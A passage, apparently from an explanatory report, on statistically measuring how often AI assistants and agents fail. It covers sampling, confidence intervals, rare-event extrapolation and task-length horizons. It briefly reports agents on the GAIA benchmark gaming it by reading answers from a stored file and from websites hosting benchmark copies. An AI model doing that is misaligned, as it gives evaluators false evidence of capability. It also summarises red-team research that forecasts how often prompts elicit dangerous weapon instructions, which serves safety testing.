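Real messages from the log avoid most of the problem, since they are in the users' own words and in the right proportions. Where no log exists, Zhao suggests asking people to phrase the request themselves, or looking at how users have edited similar requests. A language model can write hundreds of paraphrases in a minute, but they don't show how often people use each one. Some paraphrases also change the request, as when "Can I keep this book longer?", which is a renewal request, becomes "When is this book due?"

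OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly use a language other than English, so testing only with English prompts would represent those users badly. An assessor can treat languages as separate groups in the profile or as different forms of one request, but doing both would count the same variation twice.

### Charting failures by group and period

Once the assessor has the groups and their dates, a table can show where and when failures occur. In this invented example for the library, each cell gives the failure rate, with that group's share of the month's questions in brackets.

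| Kind of question | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 0.1% (72%) | 0.1% (74%) | 0.1% (78%) |
| Renewals, in English | 1% (20%) | 1% (19%) | 1% (17%) |
| Renewals, in Polish | 1% (2%) | 1% (2%) | 20% (2%) |
| Inter-library loans | 20% (6%) | 20% (5%) | 20% (3%) |
| All questions | 1.49% | 1.28% | 1.25% |

The overall rate in the bottom row falls steadily, even though in May the assistant began to fail on one in five renewal questions in Polish, twenty times as often as before. The overall rate still fell that month because readers asked fewer questions about loans, which the assistant had always handled badly. If readers had asked March's mix of questions in May, the overall rate would have been 1.87%. Recalculating every month with the same mix separates changes in the assistant's performance from changes in what people ask, but it does not explain why the performance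 changed.

The library would need luck to notice the bad cell in an ordinary random sample. Of 4,000 questions in May, 80 would be Polish renewals, and a random sample of 400 questions would include about eight of them. If the assistant fails on 20% of such questions, there is a 17% chance that it will handle all eight correctly.

Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a separate sample from each group. The library could judge all 80 Polish renewals and 100 questions from each of the other groups, 380 in all. It would expect 16 failures among the Polish renewals. It would then have to weight each group's failure rate by its share of May's questions, because the failure rate in the sample would be nearly 10%, about eight times the true rate.

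Equal samples are good for finding groups that fail often but inefficient for estimating the overall failure rate. Opening hours make up 78% of May's questions, so one chance failure among the 100 judged in that group would add 0.78 percentage points to the overall estimate. Neyman allocation, a standard rule, makes each group's sample proportional to its share of use multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. This minimises the error in the overall estimate, but using it requires a guess at p. If the library used April's failure rates with May's mix, only about 14 of 400 judgments would go to Polish renewals, because nothing had been wrong with them in April. It is safer to set a minimum sample for every group that matters and allocate the remaining judgments by the rule.

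Some cells will have few observations however the assessor samples. If only five people asked about renewals in Polish one week and one got a wrong answer, the observed rate is 20%, but it would be rash to report that as the assistant's failure rate. Ignoring the language and using the rate for all renewals would be rash too. Partial pooling is a compromise: it pulls each cell's estimate towards the average for similar cells, and pulls hardest where the cell has little data. In the form that HIP-LLM uses, rewritten for failures, the estimate is

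(failures + ν·μ) / (observations + ν)

Here μ is the average failure rate in similar cells, and ν is the number of observations that this average is worth. With μ at 1% and ν at 50, one failure in five observations gives an estimate of 2.7%, and no failures gives 0.9%. HIP-LLM infers μ and ν from all the cells in a domain, so the assessor doesn't have to fix them in advance. It repeats the calculation under a range of starting assumptions and reports the range of answers.

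The method depends on which cells the assessor considers similar. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool results within a domain, such as Python programming with C++ programming, but keep coding separate from law because they think the two draw on different skills. Tunctürk and colleagues used the same method, and none of their three models failed on chemicals with a single hazard statement, in 18 to 20 attempts each. Yet the upper estimates of their failure rates on those chemicals were 7.6%, 11.5% and 13.7%, with higher estimates for the models that failed more on the harder chemicals. That is reasonable if a model that misreads long lists is also more likely to misread short ones, but otherwise it is unfair to the model.

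Pooling can also make a real problem look smaller. With the same μ and ν, May's 16 failures in 80 Polish renewals give an estimated failure rate of 12.7% instead of 20%. That is still alarming, but with fewer observations at the same raw rate, pooling would have lowered the estimate further. The assessor should therefore print the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

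## Estimating how often it fails

Two random samples of conversations will almost certainly give slightly different failure rates. A statistical interval shows how far the estimate could plausibly be from the true rate because of this chance variation. It doesn't include errors from a mistaken judge or an unrepresentative sample, and collecting more data the same way won't fix either problem.

### An interval for demands

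In Zhao's billing example, testers estimate a serious failure rate of 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%. Zhao gives no sample size, but 12 failures in 667 independent conversations would produce both figures. The calculation uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k failures in n independent demands when each fails with probability θ:

P(k) = C(n, k) · θ^k · (1 − θ)^(n − k)

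C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n demands fail. To find the upper bound, the assessor adds the probabilities of 0 through 12 failures and raises θ until the total drops to 5%, which happens when θ is about 2.9%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with 12 or fewer failures would turn up less than one time in 20.

A two-sided 95% interval applies the same reasoning from both directions, allowing 2.5% at each end. Here it runs from 0.9% to 3.1%. Many reports instead use a shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate. The shortcut gives 0.8% to 2.8%, which is acceptable with twelve failures. With no failures, it gives an interval from 0% to 0% even for a sample of five conversations, which cannot establish that the assistant never fails.

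Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as much data. If the company kept finding failures in 1.8% of conversations, it would need to judge about 1,500 conversations to bring the interval's upper bound just under its 2.5% limit.

### When nothing fails

After n independent demands without a failure, the 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which the chance of such a clean run is 5%:

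(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, so

θ ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. A hundred demands without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3%, and a thousand support a claim that it is below about 0.3%. For the billing company's 2.5% limit, the exact formula requires 119 conversations without a serious failure. A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 requires about 30,000 conversations without one.

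Even one failure makes the test considerably longer.

| Failures in the test | Conversations needed to show a rate below 2.5% | Demands needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 188 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 250 | 62,956 |

The shortest test is also the one a good service is most likely to fail. If the assistant's true rate of serious failures is 1%, well within the limit, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 119 conversations without one. A company that can afford it should therefore plan a longer test that allows some failures.

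The company should choose the number of conversations before starting. Suppose it plans 119 conversations, sees a failure and carries on to 188, then sees another and carries on to 250. Each row of the table is valid on its own, but together they give the assistant three chances to pass. An assistant that fails in exactly 2.5% of conversations would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential methods allow for repeated looks at the data by setting stricter limits at each look.

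### Failures per hour or per mile

For systems that run continuously, exposure is measured in hours or miles. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows how this case follows from the previous one. Suppose a program handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with a small probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Ktp). The product Kp is the failure rate per hour, so the assessor can count hours instead of inputs.

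The number of failures then follows the Poisson distribution. With a rate of λ per hour and an exposure of T hours,

P(k) = e^(−λT) · (λT)^k / k!

The method for finding the interval stays the same. If an agent fails 5 times in 2,000 hours, the estimated rate is 2.5 per 1,000 hours, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 5.8. If it never fails in that time, the rule of three again gives the upper bound, which is 3 divided by the total hours, or 1.5 per 1,000 hours.

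Both distributions require failures to be independent and the rate to stay constant. Real use often violates both conditions.

### Responses that fail together

Suppose an assessor judges 2,000 responses from 200 conversations of ten responses each. Because an assistant can repeat its mistakes, a second wrong answer in the same conversation adds less information than the first. The within-conversation correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a conversation are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different conversations, and 1 if every response in a conversation has the same outcome.

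For conversations of m responses each, correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten responses and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise estimate, is 2,000 / 3.7, or about 540. If 36 of the 2,000 responses failed, ignoring the correlation gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2.4%, and allowing for it gives about 3%.

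Taking more responses from each conversation helps very little. Taking twenty from each of the same 200 conversations would double the reading but raise the effective sample only to about 600, and the effective sample could not exceed 200/0.3, or about 667, however many responses were added. Taking the same total from 400 conversations, ten from each, would raise it to about 1,080.

Assessors rarely know ρ in advance, and with few groups they cannot estimate it well. Tunctürk and colleagues ran nine chemicals through their system repeatedly and could only narrow their effective sample size to between 9 and 267. One remedy is the cluster bootstrap. The assessor draws 200 conversations at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculates the failure rate, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates gives an interval that accounts for correlation within conversations,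 because each conversation is kept whole.

Counting failures per conversation avoids this problem, but failures in different conversations can also be related. Zhao mentions that conversations may share customers, incidents or copies of the retrieved documents, and advises recording these along with the order of messages and any resets. For example, a wrong price list that stays online for an afternoon is a single event that could cause dozens of failures.

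### When failure counts vary too much

Shared causes like the price list often cause overdispersion, meaning that failure counts vary more than they would if failures were independent and occurred at a constant rate. Under the Poisson distribution, the variance of a count equals its average, so an assessor can compare the variation in the data with what chance alone would produce.

The library's assistant, for example, got 60 of 4,000 questions wrong in March. Suppose it answered 1,000 questions in each of four weeks and got 9, 12, 27 and 12 wrong, an average of 15. For each week, the assessor squares the difference between the count and the average, then divides by the average. The four results add up to 13.2. Dividing by three (the number of weeks minus one, because the average was calculated from the same data) gives a dispersion of 4.4. Purely random failures would give a figure near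 1.

The quasi-Poisson correction multiplies the standard error by about 2.1, the square root of the dispersion. This widens the 95% interval for March from about 1.1–1.9% to 0.7–2.3%. Four weeks are too few to measure the dispersion well, so even the wider interval is approximate. The correction also doesn't explain the third week, and someone at the library should find out what happened then before relying on any average that includes it.

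Pan and colleagues applied the correction to four companies' tests of driverless cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report their mileage and every disengagement, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode. A disengagement is not necessarily a crash. The researchers estimated how fast each company's disengagement rate per mile changed from month to month. The intervals here use their corrected standard errors.

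| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Dispersion | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove by far the most miles. Its rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but the interval around that estimate only just reaches zero before the correction, and after it the data are compatible with no improvement. Cruise and Pony AI improved by more than chance would explain, even after the correction.

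These records also have weaknesses. Pan and colleagues point out that dangerous driving goes unrecorded if nobody takes over, and that changes in routes or the fleet could produce the extra variation. Still, the companies disclosed events and exposure together, and outsiders could recalculate everything.

People who want to check a developer's claim about its chat assistant usually have less information. Pan and colleagues say that detailed field data are often proprietary. Suppose a developer announces that 0.5% of conversations fail. If it found 5 failures in 1,000 conversations, the interval is 0.2% to 1.2%, and if it found 500 in 100,000, the interval is about 0.46% to 0.55%. An outsider can calculate the interval only if the developer publishes the sample size. Even then, an outsider would need access to the conversations to tell whether they came from a few heavy users or how often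 the judge missed a failure, and the company has good reason to keep them private.

### Searching where failures are likely

Finding rare failures by random sampling takes a large sample. Suppose one request in 1,000 to the billing assistant concerns the account of a customer who has died, and the assistant handles 10% of these badly. These failures add 0.01 percentage points to its overall failure rate. A random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about two of these requests, and most samples of that size would contain no failures of this kind.

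Testers can instead oversample the risky requests and reweight the results, as the library could with its Polish renewals. If half of the 2,000 tests concern these accounts, each of those tests gets a weight of 0.002, which is the accounts' share of real use divided by their share of the test (0.001/0.5). If 100 of those tests fail, they add 100 × 0.002 / 2,000 to the estimated failure rate. This is the correct 0.01%, and it is now based on a hundred failures.

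The other 1,000 tests represent 99.9% of real use, so each has a weight of nearly 2. A single failure among them would add 0.1% to the estimate, ten times as much as all hundred failures in the risky group. Even if none fails, the failure rate among ordinary requests could be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three. Oversampling therefore measures a known danger well, but an assessor making a strong claim about the whole service needs other reasons to believe that ordinary requests are safe. Zhao recommends checking for very large weights for this reason.

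### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A developer may want to know about failures too rare to appear in any practical test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts them from near misses. A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the five-thousandth attempt. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a given attempt. Two prompts can both produce only safe answers in a test even though one is a thousand times as likely to produce a harmful one, and their elicitation probabilities reveal this difference.

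The method takes a few hundred or a thousand test prompts, measures each one's elicitation probability, and keeps the ten highest. It then assumes that the extremes grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Statisticians have shown that the highest values in many kinds of data approach one of three standard forms. For the form that Jones and colleagues use, the Gumbel distribution, the relation is a straight line:

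log(1/n) = a · ψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Here p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten worst prompts and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10^−4 and the worst in 1,000 has one of about 10^−3. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the double logarithm follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the worst of the 1,000 tested.

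To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then compared the predictions with measurements. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating thousands of answers.

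The predictions were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for predictions from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same predictions, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. In absolute terms the errors were under two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average logarithmic error of 2.4. It underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation.

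A developer may care more about the chance that at least one harmful answer appears somewhere in a large number of conversations. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, and each prompt gets one answer, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This quantity can be high even when every single prompt is nearly harmless. When the researchers predicted it from 1,000 prompts, the average logarithmic error was 1.3, a factor of 20. In a smaller test, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote complete answers and the researchers counted how many contained a telltale keyword. Their predictions for the worst prompt in that test had an average logarithmic error of only 0.17, a factor of 1.5.

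All these tests drew the sample and the larger set from the same source. Real users change what they ask, and attackers adapt to the model's refusals, so the predictions could be much less accurate in practice. The largest set was also at most a thousand times the size of the sample, whereas a popular assistant receives billions of prompts. No one has checked whether the line stays straight when extended that far.

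### The limit of testing alone

Some reliability requirements are too strict to confirm with any practical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would have to be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even an engineer testing 10,000 copies at the same time would wait an average of 114 years to see one fail.

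Fixing faults during testing doesn't avoid this problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, engineers removed six faults from a program, and its failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, finding the twenty-third fault would take about 340,000 years.

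Tests can sometimes run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second per test, could be tested to the same standard in 16 days. A chat assistant can also be tested quickly, because an operator can run thousands of conversations at once. Judging the answers is then likely to be the slowest step. A claim of fewer than one failure in a billion demands needs three billion failure-free answers, and a judge who checked one every second would take 95 years.

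Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

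t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. The assessor would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without a failure to give it an even chance of lasting a billion more. Feasible tests are far shorter, so most of the confidence must come from the prior, and Littlewood and Strigini asked what could justify a strong one.

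A good record with similar products is only limited evidence that a new system will be reliable enough. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the assessor started with no opinion of the method, the chance that the next system will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Mathematical proofs of correctness also help, but a proof applies to a description of the system, which may differ from the system itself.

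### A cautious use of prior evidence

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes how assessors can use such evidence in conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor specifies only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method reports the worst result from any prior consistent with those beliefs.

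Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails on no more than one demand in ten million, and has no view about the remaining 10%. The system then handles 10,000 demands without a failure. For the worst case, the method puts the 90% at exactly one in ten million and the remaining 10% at the failure rate that would do the most harm. That rate is about one failure in 10,000 demands, because a system that fails this often has a fair chance of passing the tests and then failing in use. A system with a much higher rate would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one with a much lower rate would do little harm.

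On that assumption, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands is about 0.4%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an assessor with no prior knowledge gives 9% from the same tests. The lower figure depends on the assessor's 90% prior confidence. If the assessor can justify only 50%, the worst case rises to 2.6%.

Salako and Muhammad mention several kinds of evidence that could support such a belief, including long successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process. These suit a small protection system for a nuclear plant better than a language model, whose developers cannot determine its behaviour by reading the code. It is hard to see what evidence would make anyone 90% sure that a chat assistant fails less than once in ten million questions.

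*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), extend the approach to tests that may not be independent. Salako and Muhammad cite research of this kind as showing that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly. The most conservative prior for one claim may also not be the most conservative for another, so an assessor has to repeat the search for each claim.

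Readers of the 1993 paper often credited it with setting a fixed limit on what anyone could prove, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had proposed no such limit. What an assessor can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence the decision requires. They added that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about whether the test equipment and the judge were right had become more important.

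## Failure across repeated runs and longer tasks

Two agents with the same failure rate can differ in how reliably they repeat a success. Suppose both fail on 10% of attempts, but one always fails the same tenth of tasks and completes the rest, while the other fails at random, whatever the task. If a tester runs every task five times, the first agent succeeds all five times on 90% of tasks, and the second does so on only about 59% (0.9^5).

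### Repeating the same task

All-of-k scoring gives an agent credit for a task only if it succeeds on all k attempts. Researchers often write this score as pass^k, which is easy to confuse with pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| Agent | One attempt | All of five attempts | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on the same 10% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
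| Fails at random 10% of the time | 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

The column that matters depends on how the agent is used. A programmer who can test each attempt and discard failures would prefer the second agent. An office that needs the same report compiled every weekday would prefer the first, as long as the report isn't among the tasks it always fails. Users of the first agent can also learn which tasks not to give it.

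Real agents fall somewhere between the two. If an agent succeeds on a given task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. The all-of-k score is the average of p^k over all tasks. To estimate p^k for a task with y successes in n attempts, an assessor can calculate

C(y, k) / C(n, k)

Evaluators can estimate the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed by taking the share of possible sets of k recorded attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With four successes in five attempts, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates the chance on average.

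METR, a nonprofit, tests real agents mainly on software tasks and publishes the results of repeated runs. In METR's data, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent (reported in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Much of the failure in these runs therefore seems to depend on the task, as it does for the first agent.

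### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Where a model's settings allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in server load.

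They also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents to rate their own confidence. They used the results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed formats and reworded instructions |
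| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The outcome metric for a task is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the observed share of successes. It is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. An agent that fails at random 10% of the time would average about 0.71 over five runs, and one that always fails on the same tasks would score 1. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task unless all its runs agreed, and the researchers corrected it after several readers pointed out the error.

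An agent can get a high consistency score by failing every time. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, nearly as high as the 0.85 of an agent with 80% accuracy. The lowest score, 0.55, is for an agent with 50.3% accuracy. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because an agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)^2. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0 at 50%, so agents with accuracy near 50% can be the most inconsistent. An assessor who wants to know whether an agent succeeds reliably also needs all-of-k scores.

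The tracker's 15 agents range from 16.7% to 80% in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The tracker covers models up to about mid-2026. Later models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones. They were slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

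The gains also differ by metric. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Calibration improved, but discrimination on GAIA did not, and in some recent models it got worse. Users need both. If an agent reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

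These results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single agent program built around the model. The GAIA results also needed correction. While auditing the GAIA program, Princeton researchers found that agents could reach the correct answers through a file stored beside the task, and that many had gone directly to websites hosting copies of the benchmark. An agent that looks up the answers can be accurate and consistent, but neither result would carry over to tasks whose answers aren't online.

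### Longer tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for lifetimes, describes this with two quantities. Survival, S(t), is the probability of reaching point t without a failure. Hazard is the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far. If the hazards of successive steps are h₁, h₂ and so on, survival after n steps is

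S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

If the hazard is the same at every step, this becomes the earlier formula (1 − θ)^N, with steps in place of questions. "Failure" here means an error that spoils the result, so a mistake that the agent notices and repairs does not count.

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, which may be far more or less time than an agent takes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to each agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths and used it to estimate the agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

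Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves: an agent has a constant hazard for each minute of human time. Success then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope, and the 50% horizon T is the agent's half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. One would expect this pattern if a long task were a series of short ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. An agent that can do a day's work therefore can't necessarily do two days' work by continuing, because a 50% chance of completing the first day's work would mean only a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

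The formula gives a horizon for any success rate p:

T_p = T · ln p / ln 0.5

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/69 of it. As a first test, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them only roughly three times shorter.

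*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative model that does not involve steps. It treats an attempt as a contest between the agent and the task, where the task's length measures its strength as a rating measures a chess player's. In the simplest version, the chance of success is T / (T + t), where t is the task's length and T is the agent's 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

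The table compares both predictions with the results for two models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours in May 2026. The model's 80% horizon comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which took the figure from a social media post.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Mythos Preview |
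|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 59 minutes | at least 16 hours |
| 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard | 19 minutes | at least 5.2 hours |
| 80% horizon predicted by the contest model | 15 minutes | at least 4 hours |
| Reported 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The constant-hazard model overestimates both 80% horizons, and the error for Mythos is larger if its true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours. But this is a weak test of either model, because METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. METR also reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve, so an error in the curve's slope would change the ratio between them.

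### Whether the hazard changes during a task

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the hazard to rise or fall, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the timescale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. (A κ of about 0.69 would reproduce both figures for Mythos.) Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard.

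If the hazard falls over the course of a task, an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, and its supervisor could watch it a little less closely. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard is constant within each task. This could happen, for example, if half of all tasks at every length were hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half were easy, with a half-life of eight hours.

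| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | Prediction from the one-hour result, with one constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 6% |

The agent succeeds on eight-hour tasks four times as often as predicted, because nearly all its successes at that length are on easy tasks. A single curve fitted to the fourth column would show a falling hazard, meaning that the agent's chance of failing in the next minute drops the longer it has worked without failing, even though the hazard doesn't fall on any individual task.

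Ord had warned about this in a 2025 footnote. He raised the same possibility for people, who succeeded on about half of METR's 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of its 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard predicts about 6% for the 12-hour tasks. A sample that mixes skilled and less skilled people could produce that pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

Zhao shows that, for the kind of curve METR fits, a slope that suggests a falling hazard is equally compatible with a constant or even rising hazard within each task, given a suitable mix of difficulties. Collecting more tasks of each length would make the curve more precise but would not distinguish between these possibilities.

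Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to complete a two-hour task twice as to complete a comparable four-hour task once, since both require four hours without a failure. In the invented table, the agent completes a hard two-hour task twice in a row with probability 0.25^2 and an easy one with probability 0.84^2. These average about 38%, the same as the success rate for four-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, the agent is more likely to complete the two-hour task twice than the four-hour task once. If the hazard falls, it is less likely to.

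Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's runs and found no model for which the data clearly favoured a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the older release, the data favoured a rising one. The results from the newer release are less clear. Three of five leading models showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs launched at different times, so that a temporary server problem could not make them agree. None of ten models showed a rising hazard when Zhao kept only tasks whose lengths were measured by having people do them.

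A related result supports the same conclusion. Zhao reports Merlet Echavarría's finding that the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard were constant, that length would be four times shorter.

These tests rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm, especially that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a genuine result could arise either because errors build up as an agent works or because tasks that take people longer are disproportionately difficult for agents. Researchers would have to vary the length of the same task to tell these explanations apart.

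*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fits a straight line, a threshold and a geometric curve to data from 10,664 recorded runs. The geometric curve, in which the agent has the same chance of failing at every step, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. That supports Ord's original idea, but with only two alternatives, the geometric curve could also have fit best if the chance of failing changed slowly from step to step.

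In the remaining eight, success followed a threshold or a cliff. Strong models succeeded almost every time up to a certain task length, then began to fail. An operator who tested such a model only below that length would see no sign of the later failures and could not safely extrapolate to longer tasks. How quickly success declined depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

### How far to trust a horizon

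Most people who want to hand over a job need a success rate well above 50%. METR's original study could not confidently measure horizons even at a 95% success rate, and curves that agree in the middle diverge at the ends. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and that both the Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve pass through Mythos's reported 80% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
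|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| Log-logistic | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes |
| Weibull | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes |

The last two differ by a factor of two at 99%, although they agree exactly at 50% and 80%. The gap can be much larger when each curve is fitted separately. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull then gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic's. Of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared, the Weibull fitted seven better and the log-logistic the other seven, so the data do not favour either curve. An operator who needs 99% success will have to test many short tasks directly.

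Even the 50% horizon becomes uncertain once an agent can do most of the available tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated this horizon at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results gave little evidence of where its limit was.

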